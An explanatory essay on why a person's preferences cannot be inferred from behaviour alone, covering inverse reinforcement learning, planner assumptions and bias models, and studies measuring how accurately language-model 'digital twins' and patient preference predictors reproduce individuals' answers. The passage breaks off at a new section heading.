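An observer who concludes from Nadia's refusals that she prefers the series is assuming something about how she turns what she wants into what she does. Anyone who uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from behaviour has to write that kind of assumption down. The assumption is the planner, and it has to cover a person's errors as well as their reasoning. The method then has four steps:

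1. Record what the person does in each situation.
2. Choose a planner.
3. Work out how someone with that planner would behave under each candidate reward function.
4. Keep the reward function that best matches the record.

### Nine evenings in ten

Omar scrolls on his phone on nine evenings in ten and reads a novel on the tenth. A common choice of planner is Boltzmann rationality, under which people sometimes pick the worse option at random, but do so less often when it is much worse. If Δu is the utility of scrolling minus the utility of reading, then:

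chance of scrolling = e^(βΔu) / (1 + e^(βΔu))

The number β describes how consistently Omar picks the option he prefers. If β is 0, he chooses at random, and if β is very large, he almost always picks the better option. Since he scrolls nine times as often as he reads, e^(βΔu) must be 9, so βΔu is ln 9, or about 2.2. His choices determine only this product. Δu is 2.2 if β is 1, 0.22 if β is 10, and −2.2 if β is −1, which would mean that Omar prefers reading but usually scrolls. Watching him for another year would give a more precise value for βΔu but would not separate β from Δu. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the same is true of longer sequences of choices.

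The difference between 2.2 and 0.22 is usually harmless because it is only a change of scale. The minus sign matters because it determines whether someone who wants to help Omar should find him better videos or hide his phone. Nobody would take the β = −1 explanation seriously, but only because of what people already believe about each other. The record of Omar's evenings contains no evidence against it.

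Other planners are more plausible. Suppose Omar is present-biased and counts anything after today at half its value. Scrolling gives him 6.2 units of utility at once. Reading gives him nothing that evening but 8 units later, when he is glad to have finished the book. Reading therefore seems worth only 4 units to him in the evening. The gap is again 2.2, so with a β of 1 he scrolls nine evenings in ten. If he counted the future in full, reading would be better by 1.8. Or he may want neither activity and scroll on most evenings out of habit, because he did so the evening before.

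| Explanation | Utility of scrolling minus reading | What would help him |
|---|---|---|
| He prefers scrolling and sometimes errs (β = 1) | 2.2 | Better videos |
| The same, with fewer errors for a given gap (β = 10) | 0.22 | Better videos |
| He usually does what he wants least (β = −1) | −2.2 | Hiding the phone |
| He is present-biased | −1.8, with the future counted in full | A phone lock that he can set in the morning |
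| He acts from habit and wants neither | 0 | Nothing |

All five explanations predict that he will scroll on nine evenings in ten, so a program that only had to predict his evenings could use any of them.

### When a change of scale matters

Rescaling is harmless only if β is the same for all of a person's choices. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, examines what happens when it varies because people pay more attention to some comparisons than to others. In his model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing one option over another is

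default + attention × difference in utility

where the default covers influences such as the order of the options. Choices reveal only the total. A person who chooses each of two options half the time may value them equally, or may value them very differently and have missed the difference.

Suppose Omar would rate three films 2, 1 and 0 if he considered them carefully. He picks the best film over the middle one 60% of the time, the best over the worst 60% of the time, and the middle over the worst 88% of the time, because the worst film's faults are obvious when he sees it beside the middle one. In every pair, he more often picks the film he would rate higher. But a program that assumes the same β for every pair will rank the middle film first, because its large margin over the worst film raises its score too much.

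Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in 15,001 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. He found that no set of scores, one for each model, could fully explain the votes. The misfit was small, though, and it may have come from combining the votes of people with different tastes.

### Wanting the steps or the result

Many choices also have later consequences, which creates another ambiguity. Suppose Omar keeps his novel upstairs and has to fetch it before he can read. One reward function gives him 5 for reading and 0 for everything else. Another gives him 5 for climbing the stairs, 0 for reading, and −5 for coming back down without having read. Both total 5 if he fetches the book and reads it, and 0 if he stays on the sofa or comes back without reading, so they predict the same behaviour. But if someone leaves the book on the sofa, the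 first reward function implies that he will be at least as keen to read, while the second implies that reading no longer involves the only part he valued, climbing the stairs.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) concludes that no estimation method can solve the general problem from behaviour alone. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which the reward for an action is defined as the logarithm of how often the person does it in a given situation. For Omar, scrolling gets ln 0.9, about −0.1, and reading gets ln 0.1, about −2.3. The difference of 2.2 fits his behaviour perfectly. This definition fits any behaviour, including long and careful plans, but it treats each step as something the person values for its own sake.

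Economists often deal with this by setting the reward for one action, such as doing nothing, to 0 in every situation. If coming downstairs without reading must have a reward of 0, only the first of Omar's two reward functions remains possible. This gives a definite answer, but the wrong one if Omar hates having climbed the stairs for nothing. It is better to change the situation and watch him again, for example by putting the book on the sofa. Some predictions don't need the experiment, because every reward function that fits the existing data gives the same prediction.

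### Any reward function fits any behaviour

However, watching Omar in new situations doesn't reveal his planner. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, suppose that an observer already knows exactly what a person would do in every possible situation. They then ask whether the observer can divide that behaviour into what the person wants and how the person acts on it.

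Their first result is that behaviour can't be uniquely divided into a reward function and a planner. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is almost trivial, since the planner can ignore the reward function. For example, Omar might want above all to learn the trombone but have a planner that makes him scroll on nine evenings in ten, regardless of what he wants.

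Armstrong and Mindermann also consider how badly a helper could do in this position. They measure this by regret, which is how much less a person gets than the best available course of action would have given him. They apply a 2017 proof by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever a helper does without knowing someone's reward function, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

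Suppose the helper has to get Omar either to scroll or to read, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to him. The largest possible regret is 2, which occurs if the helper picks an activity worth −1 when the other is worth 1. If the helper tosses a coin, its expected regret in that case is 1, and no other strategy has a better worst case. Leaving Omar alone doesn't avoid the risk, because he then mostly scrolls, which may be the activity worth −1.

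This is a worst-case bound, so it doesn't imply that a helper is likely to do so badly. A helper that can rule out some reward functions may be able to guarantee a much better result, but ruling them out requires an assumption that doesn't come from the behaviour.

### Why simplicity does not help

The trombone explanation is contrived, and scientists usually prefer simple explanations to contrived ones. The second result is that this preference, known as Occam's razor, doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They show that three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

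- The person wants nothing, and his planner produces his behaviour regardless.
- At every moment he wants to do exactly what he is doing, and his planner picks whatever has the highest immediate reward.
- At every moment he wants to avoid exactly what he is doing, and his planner picks whatever has the lowest immediate reward.

These are simple because any explanation of someone's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that generates the behaviour. Each of the three is that program plus a few extra lines.

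That program may even contain a sensible account of what Omar wants, because the shortest way to predict his chess moves may be to work out which ones will help him win. Under the first absurd explanation, that whole calculation can be part of the planner even though Omar doesn't want to win.

A sensible explanation of someone's behaviour also has an opposite that is almost exactly as simple. If Omar plays a game fairly well, his moves are equally consistent with trying to win and being fairly good at it, or trying to lose and being bad at it. The two explanations differ only by two minus signs, one in front of the reward function and one in front of the planner.

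Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how large each of a person's biases is and when it operates. Even if the conjecture is false, the sensible explanation would at best be about as simple as the absurd ones and its own opposite. The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is a single character, but they would already have to know which explanation was sensible.

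Other definitions of simplicity don't seem to help either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that versions of the problem remain even if slow programs count as more complex. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be similarly complex would exclude the three absurd explanations, but it would allow others that split the behaviour arbitrarily between the two.

### Assuming errors that psychologists have found

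Psychologists have found many systematic errors that people make, so developers can choose a planner that includes them rather than treating every planner as equally plausible. But it is hard to know which error a person is making. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. The obvious explanation is that she underestimated how long the work would take. A program that assumed she was present-biased might instead infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she could write it again.

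Even knowing the right kind of bias may not be enough to infer what a person wants. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider someone deciding whether to join a gym. As in Beshears and colleagues' investment example, the plan seems worthwhile in advance but not when the effort is due. Someone who doesn't foresee this change of mind will join and never exercise. Someone who does foresee it won't join, and someone who sticks to the original plan will join and exercise. All three could have the same preferences, but an observer could wrongly infer from their behaviour that they want different things.

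Skalse and Abate then suppose that the observer knows the planner exactly and has unlimited data from one environment. They prove that, in nearly every environment with a limited number of steps, this still isn't enough to work out what a person who discounts the future unusually steeply should do without that bias. For example, suppose a developer knows that Omar halves the value of anything after today and that his β is 1. Both rows of this table fit how he spends his evenings.

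| Scrolling, at once | Reading, later | Gap as it seems in the evening | Gap with the future counted in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 | 8 | 6.2 − 4 = 2.2 | −1.8 |
| 3.2 | 2 | 3.2 − 1 = 2.2 | 1.2 |

In the first row Omar would be better off reading, whereas in the second he is right to scroll. The developer could find out which row is correct by asking him in the morning to commit to one activity for the evening. Both activities are then in the future, so he halves the value of both. He would commit to scrolling about 29% of the time in the first case and 65% in the second. An advance choice like this would also help with Nadia's television, but here the developer can use it to tell the two cases apart only because he or she already knows what Omar's bias is and how strong it is.

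### What a correctly modelled error reveals

A person's errors can help an observer learn how strongly he prefers one option to another. If Omar never made mistakes, he would scroll every evening even if he preferred it only slightly, and nobody could tell from his evenings how much he preferred it. His occasional evening with a novel gives some evidence of how much, provided the observer knows how he errs. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reports a similar limit for people who are still learning to get what they want. If an observer knows only that such a person's average regret will shrink towards zero, it can work out which action she prefers in each situation but not how she ranks the other actions.

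In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured this effect by simulating people with various biases, such as optimism and short-sightedness, and trying to infer their reward functions from their behaviour. In one simulation, a car had to merge into traffic. Drivers who planned far ahead merged in much the same way however much they cared about speed, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about which of four reward functions they had. Short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed tried to overtake instead. When drivers planned only three steps ahead, observing their behaviour removed about half of the uncertainty about their reward function. In simpler simulations, every bias except one based on loss aversion made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did, at one or more strengths of the bias.

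These gains required the program to know the bias. When Chan and colleagues had it treat biased people's mistakes as random, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength was still better than assuming random error, which is encouraging for developers who borrow rough models from psychology. The researchers used simulated people because nobody has a reliable record of a real person's reward function to check the results against. A program that uses the wrong planner for a real person will still produce a reward function, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that this function can be well defined without being the person's own.

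### Asking people to compare two courses of action

Developers also infer reward functions by showing people two short clips of behaviour and asking which they prefer. This requires a model of how people compare clips, and the usual model assumes that they tend to prefer the one with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, suggest that people prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one whose decisions are closer to the best available. For example, one clip might show a car speeding towards a brick wall it hasn't hit yet, and the other a car avoiding a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, but most people would probably prefer the second.

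Knox and colleagues prove that if people compare clips by regret, unlimited comparisons are enough to recover a reward function with the same best courses of action as the true one. If people compare clips by total reward, unlimited comparisons may not be enough. For example, if people never make errors, their answers may reveal only how they rank the outcomes, and, as in the umbrella example, that ranking doesn't determine which risks are worth taking.

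Adding a constant to every reward can also change what a robot does, unless all its options take the same number of steps. A robot that loses 1 point per step will hurry to its destination, but one that gains 1 point per step will avoid arriving. If a person compares two clips with the same number of steps, the constant adds the same amount to both totals, so her answers don't show which robot she wants.

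The regret model also predicted real people's comparisons better in a delivery game that the researchers designed. The model requires people to recognise a good decision, which is easier in a simple game than in choosing a pension. The proof that the model permits recovery doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because it relies on an assumption about how people compare clips.

### Learning the errors from data

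Developers might avoid choosing a bias by having a program learn the planner along with the reward function. When Shah and colleagues tried this, they needed further assumptions. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. But the same behaviour could still come from someone who always does what is best under one reward function or someone who always does what is worst under the opposite one. So they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the situations.

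The second option resembles how people get to know each other. If Omar runs for a train, his friends can safely assume that he wants to catch it. If he often misses trains, they learn that he leaves too little time, and they can allow for this when they interpret his other behaviour. But that allowance may be wrong in other areas, because someone who misjudges how long journeys take may still make good decisions about how to spend his evenings.

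Shah and colleagues tested the idea on artificial agents moving around a grid. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong one, but it required replacing exact planning with a neural network that approximated it, and this lost much more accuracy than learning the planner gained. They concluded that developers will need to combine data with what psychologists know about biases. Better networks might reduce the loss, but they wouldn't remove the need for the assumptions.

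*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) considers the narrower question of whether an observer can detect bias in how users learn from an AI system's responses. A biased user can behave exactly like an unbiased one in an environment with a different scale, so observing behaviour alone doesn't reveal the bias.

### Evidence from outside the choice

Asking Omar what he wants does not by itself show which explanation is right, because his answers are also behaviour that the planner has to cover. If he says he wishes he read more, most people would take this as support for the present-biased explanation. But even an observer who knew everything he would ever say and do would have to assume that his words usually reflect what he wants. This assumption is often reasonable, and much weaker than assuming a particular bias, but no record of his words can establish it on its own.

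How long someone takes over a choice might help to show whether two options are close in value. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice showed which bar was probably closer but almost nothing about how large the difference was. Response times did vary with the difference, averaging 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. These judgements had right answers, however, and choices between a novel and a phone may not work the same way. Response times also don't reveal the sign of β, since someone who reliably picked what he wanted least could do it quickly.

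Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob's confidence suggests that his may be even stronger. She calls his bet instead of folding. She may want to win his money and think, based on the cards, that he is probably bluffing. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will. She would call in either case, but a program that calculated the odds from the cards would differ from one that assessed Bob's manner, and anyone who could read the program could tell them apart.

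A brain doesn't come with labels like the ones in a program. If a scan showed that Omar picked up his phone without comparing it with anything, this would support the habit explanation. But someone would first have to establish which brain activity amounts to comparing two options and which amounts to wanting one. Researchers usually do this by matching people's brain activity to what they say and choose, so they would need to assume how what people say and choose relates to what they want.

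### Who chooses the assumption

People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what it is reasonable to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, because nobody can derive them from observation alone. The least controversial ones about Omar are that he wants roughly the same things from week to week and is usually better than chance at getting them. These rule out the trombone and a β of −1. They don't settle whether he enjoys scrolling, is present-biased or acts from habit, so anyone who wants to help him needs a more specific assumption about which of his evenings are mistakes.

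At present, developers usually choose it, often without presenting it as a choice. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that they normally treat β as a fixed number representing random noise in people's answers. It proposes lowering β where a cognitive bias is likely, so that those answers count for less. That seems an improvement, but someone still has to decide where bias is likely. Two companies could cite the same record of Omar's evenings to support different assumptions. One that earns money from the time he spends scrolling has a reason to assume that he prefers to scroll, while one that sells phone locks has a reason to assume that he is present-biased.

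Omar has a better claim than either company to decide which evenings were mistakes, since that depends partly on what he thinks is worth doing. He doesn't have the same authority over how steeply he discounts the future, which an observer might measure better than he can. His judgement of his own mistakes may also be unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing arguments for the other side. A developer can still tell him which assumption the system uses and let him reject it. More data about his behaviour won't correct a wrong assumption that fits everything he does.

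## How accurately current AI systems reproduce individual people

A program doesn't need to model why Omar scrolls in order to predict how he will spend his evenings. For most current reconstructions, developers give an AI system all the data they have about a person, without a model of how that person plans, and count how often it predicts the person's answers correctly. Researchers often call these systems digital twins, though the name overstates how closely most of them match the person.

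### How developers build and test a reconstruction

The simplest method is to give a language model the person's interviews, survey answers or other records in its prompt (the text it reads before replying) and tell it to answer as that person would. The alternative is fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of people's answers. With either method, developers hold back some of the person's answers and use them to test the predictions.

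Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spoke to each of them for about two hours, asking about their life story and their views on current issues and improvising follow-up questions. The participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, a long-established survey of attitudes and circumstances, completed a personality questionnaire, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated the survey, questionnaire and games so that the researchers could measure how closely their two sets of responses matched.

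The researchers have since revised the paper, and the current version uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. They removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview or with each other, to keep the model from copying answers. Even so, the interviews contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions, and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, if a participant mentioned being a full-time student, the model could infer that she probably had no supervisor at work.

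The sample's most common answer to each of the 150 survey questions would have been right 59.3% of the time. A model given only a person's demographics was right 60.4% of the time, and one given a short self-description was right 59.7% of the time, so neither was much more accurate than the most common answer. Accuracy rose to 69.4% with the interview, 69.3% with the person's other survey answers, and 72.8% with both. Participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

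The model still scored 67.1% when the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview transcript. It scored 68.7% when they replaced the transcript with a bullet-point summary, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the facts people mentioned rather than how they talked.

Park and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller model on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the questions it would be tested on. It scored 75.2% on people it had not been trained on. A much older technique, which combines many simple decision trees, scored 72.6% using only demographics and survey answers, about the same as Claude with all the data in its prompt. Unlike Claude, the decision trees were trained on other participants' answers.

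### What a score of 72.8% is worth

The first version of this research, in 2024, became known for an 85% figure, which was the model's accuracy on the survey divided by participants' retest agreement. People often repeat it as if the model had got 85% of the answers right, and *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an accuracy of about 85%.

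The same calculation on the current figures gives 72.8 / 79.5, or 92%. That sounds close to perfect, but always giving the commonest answer would score 75% by this measure without any information about the individual. A more informative measure is how much of the distance between the commonest answer and retest agreement the model covers:

(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 13.5 / 20.2, or about 67%

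| Predictor | Answers matched | As a share of retest agreement | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned on interviews and surveys | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A model can do better than retest agreement, though even the last column is based on the assumption that it can't. Suppose someone gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time. Two of her answers will agree with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. A model that always predicts her usual answer will be right 90% of the time, so it would score 110% by the ratio method.

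The highest score a perfect model could expect depends on how people's inconsistency is spread across the questions. If every question were yes-or-no and everyone were equally inconsistent on all of them, retest agreement of 79.5% would mean that people gave their usual answer about 88.4% of the time. A perfect model would then score 88.4%, and Claude would have closed only 46% of the gap. But if people were completely consistent on 59% of the questions and answered the other 41% at random, no model could be expected to beat 79.5%. The real limit is presumably between these two figures, though many of the real questions have more than two options, and people who remember their answers from two weeks earlier will look more consistent than they are. These figures are averages over a thousand people, and measuring the accuracy of the model of any one person takes many questions.

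### Near misses and the average person

Some researchers give credit for near misses, which raises their scores. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) published 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other topics, so that anyone could build digital twins from them. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the original twins had an average accuracy of 71.7%, or about 87.7% of the agreement between people's own answers when they were asked the same questions twice.

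This looks much like the result on the General Social Survey, but the score is calculated differently. The distance between the predicted and real answers is divided by the length of the scale, then subtracted from 1. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. A twin that always answered 4 on this scale could never score below 0.5. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) counted only exact matches on 600 test cases from the same data. A small OpenAI model that read all of a person's earlier answers scored about 57%, and picking out the answers most relevant to each question raised that to about 62%.

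Toubia and other researchers later gave these twins a much harder test. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025, since published in Science Advances), they invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. They then asked the twins the same questions. Each twin was a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with one person's 500 or so earlier answers in the prompt.

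| What the predictor knew | Accuracy, with credit for near misses | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person (GPT-4.1 alone) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins beat random answers by 0.119, but GPT-4.1 achieved 0.105 of that without any information about the person. Going from 14 demographic facts to more than 500 answers added 0.002, which could easily be chance. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which had models predict people's personality scores from their writing, likewise concludes that a low average error isn't evidence that a model has captured the individual.

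The correlations are a better test of that, because they measure whether a twin gives higher answers for people who give higher answers themselves. Suppose two people of similar background rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that predicts 3 for both and a model that predicts 3 and 5 are each off by one point per person, but only the second puts the two people in the right order. The extra information did improve the twins' correlations, and the difference was statistically significant. Still, a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

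Park and colleagues report far higher correlations for personality, up to 0.86, but Peng and colleagues point out that the earlier study calculated them differently, across questions for each person. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports the two kinds of correlation separately. A model that gave everybody the same answers could match each person's pattern quite well, because nearly everyone would rather have a free afternoon than a visit to the dentist, but it would be useless for telling people apart. In Park and colleagues' results, the model given only demographics had a correlation of 0.73 for personality, yet its average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as assigning everybody the sample's average. The correlation was therefore no evidence that the model captured much about individuals. Adding interviews and surveys cut the error to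 0.47, about halfway to the 0.30 by which people differed from themselves two weeks later.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues looked for patterns in the twins' mistakes and describe five.

The twins' answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the generic answers of GPT-4.1, the model the twins ran on, than to those of the people the twins were supposed to copy. The twins also relied on stereotypes, since their answers were closer still to the model's predictions from demographics alone. Accuracy tended to be lower for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views. The twins' answers also expressed more trust in other people, and more acceptance of algorithms that screen job applicants, than the answers of the people they copied.

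Finally, the twins were too rational and too well informed. They tended to answer factual questions correctly even when their originals didn't. They failed to follow the default option in a newly designed experiment but followed it strongly in a famous one, probably because the model's training data included descriptions of the famous one. This is a good reason to distrust any test that uses well-known questions.

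Changing the model made little difference. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the twins' data, and the best correlation from any set-up was 0.232.

Park and colleagues looked for the same distortions and got more encouraging results. Their demographic model matched a generic model on 75% of answers and the real person on 61%, consistent with Peng and colleagues' findings. With interviews and surveys, it matched the generic model less often (64%) and the person more often (73%). Across eight measures of distortion, the extra information typically closed about half the gap between the demographic model and real people, but it didn't reduce the excess rationality at all.

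It isn't obvious why the two studies differ so much. Interviews can't fully explain the gap, because Park and colleagues got equally good results from survey answers alone. Their model was newer, but Peng and colleagues' attempts with other models suggest that this doesn't fully explain it either. The choice of questions probably matters a great deal. Attitudes to politics, religion and family tend to go together, so knowing a few of them helps a lot in predicting the rest, whereas knowing a person's views on religion may help very little in predicting whether she would share a particular article. Peng and colleagues have made their data public, so running the newest models on it would be a fairly cheap way to find out.

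### New topics and changed circumstances

A useful reconstruction would also have to stay accurate when circumstances change. Li, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *HugAgent*, had a chatbot interview 54 people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning (the rules on what may be built where). Models read part of each interview and inferred what the person currently believed, such as whether more reliable technology would make her more or less favourable to cameras. They also predicted how she would respond to a change, such as keeping the footage for only two days. Predictions of her response counted as correct if they were within two points on a ten-point scale, or one point on a five-point scale.

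| | Commonest answer | Best model | Retest agreement | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current beliefs | 65.8% | 77.6% | 84.8% | 62% |
| Response to a change | 58.2% | 68.6% | 85.7% | 38% |

Only 13 people supplied usable retests, so the figures in the last column are rough. But the models clearly found it harder to predict people's views under changed circumstances, even with the more lenient scoring. Their main error was predicting that views would stay the same. On healthcare, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right only 49% of the time about whether a person's view would shift, although when a view did shift, it usually got the direction right. Giving the models more of the interview tended to help them predict current beliefs but made almost no difference to predicting changes.

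Li and colleagues then had GPT-4o predict a person's views on one topic, such as zoning, from her interview on another, such as healthcare. It got 58.5% of current beliefs right with only demographics, 58.6% with her interview on a different topic, and 74.7% with her interview on the same topic. The researchers conclude that the models were matching associations within a topic, without a consistent representation of the person.

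That may be right, but there may also have been little to find, because a person's views on zoning may have little to do with her views on surveillance. Park and colleagues' interviews did help with questions on many subjects, but they lasted two hours and covered people's whole lives, while Li and colleagues' interviews had only 8 to 20 questions and answers. GPT-4o is also an old model by now. Still, someone who has only discussed her shopping with an AI system should be wary of its guesses about where she would like to live.

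### Patients who cannot speak

Doctors faced this problem long before language models existed. If a patient is in a coma and has left no instructions, most American states direct doctors to ask a relative or other surrogate what the patient would have chosen. To test how accurately surrogates predict such choices, researchers describe a scenario, such as a stroke followed by months in a coma, to people who can still speak for themselves, and ask whether they would want doctors to restart their heart. Each person's surrogate separately predicts the answer.

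Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) report in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* that surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences about 68% of the time, across 16 studies with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs. Surrogates the patient had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives a median accuracy of 71%, with the middle half of results between 64% and 75%.

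Discussing a patient's wishes beforehand seems to improve surrogates' accuracy less than one would hope. Shalowitz and colleagues found no benefit overall, although the dementia review includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes were more accurate. *I Wish I Knew* suggests that such conversations mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know, which is little help if they then guess wrong.

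Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates with a crude rule. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and will refuse it otherwise. On the scenarios where they could test both, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier. Smucker, Houts and colleagues had found much the same with 401 older outpatients in *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices* (2000). The surrogates these patients had chosen knew them personally, but on average their predictions were no more accurate than assuming every patient had the most common preference.

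In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical model called the patient preference predictor. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, the model would use large surveys to estimate an incapacitated patient's preferences from characteristics such as age, religion and education. Critics objected that even an accurate prediction from group averages doesn't respect the patient as an individual. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed fine-tuning a language model on the patient's own data.

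In 2026 they acknowledged that they had not yet finished and formally tested a detailed prototype. The closest thing to a test so far is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. It compared three models, one using demographic data, one using data typical of health records, and one using richer information about individual preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' own partners, with a best accuracy of 70.6%. The models used machine-learning methods other than language models. Starke and Jox, who worked on the study, had earlier criticized the language-model proposal.

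Whether 70.6% is impressive depends on how many participants wanted resuscitation. If 65% did, predicting "yes" for everyone would have scored 65%, and the models would have added less than six points. NUS Medicine's project page, *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype, and the same caution applies. This is the developers' own figure, and it would mean less if participants had seen the system's recommendation before saying whether they agreed, because people readily accept preferences that someone else attributes to them.

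No test of this kind can check the predictions that matter most, which are those about patients who have already lost capacity. Earp and colleagues concede that nobody can ask these patients whether a prediction is right, and that a patient who recovers may no longer want what she wanted before. They suggest two tests. One would compare predictions with competent people's answers to carefully described scenarios. The other, where possible, would use only earlier data to predict what people say shortly before they lose capacity. Until someone does the second test, predictions will be compared with what people say while they can still decide for themselves, usually about an illness they don't have.

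### Choices with something at stake

Most of the results so far concern answers that had no consequences for the person giving them. Park and colleagues' economic games are an exception. In one of them, the dictator game, a participant decides how to split some money with another person. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from demographics missed participants' choices by 0.27 on average. With interviews and surveys added, the error was 0.29. Predicting the sample's average for everybody would have given an error of 0.28, and participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Two hours of conversation and a long survey therefore did not improve the model's predictions of how a person would split money with a stranger.

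The simulated players too often chose whatever earned them the most. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's values but not how they act on them when they stand to gain or lose. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.24, but mainly by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

A person's own past choices should be better evidence, if the method can use them. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 examples of how a person had allocated kidneys between patients, then asked them to predict that person's other decisions. The examples produced little or no systematic improvement. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 examples predicted 82% of the decisions correctly, or 76% when people could also say they were undecided. The examples therefore contained useful information that the language models didn't extract. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, Claude did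 extract some information from people's lottery choices, though no more than a standard economic model did.

In all of these studies, researchers predicted what people said or chose at the time. Park and colleagues predicted survey answers, personality scores and moves in a game. Peng and colleagues predicted mostly attitudes and intentions, Li and colleagues predicted reported beliefs, and the medical researchers predicted hypothetical treatment decisions. Some of the survey questions were about facts rather than preferences, such as whether someone has a supervisor at work. None of the researchers checked whether people were later glad of what a model had predicted for them, or would have endorsed it on reflection.

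No one measured a whole utility function either. A model could match all 150 of Nadia's survey answers, including one about how much her family matters to her, and still fail to predict how many evenings of television she would give up to phone her father.

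## On what grounds an outside system could know a person's preferences better

Nadia might not know how many evenings of television she would give up to phone her father either. A system can be wrong about her fairly often and still be wrong less often than she is. But someone who says that a system knows her preferences better than she does could mean any of three things:

- The system forecasts her better than she forecasts herself. To prove this, someone would have to write down both forecasts in advance and compare them with what she then does or feels.
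- The system spots mistakes that she would admit. To prove this, someone would have to show her the mistake and find that she agrees, and not only because someone told her so.
- The system knows her idealised preferences, the ones she would have with better information and reasoning. Nobody can observe these, so a proof would need a theory of what better reasoning is, and a reason for her to accept that theory.

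### People's forecasts of their own behaviour

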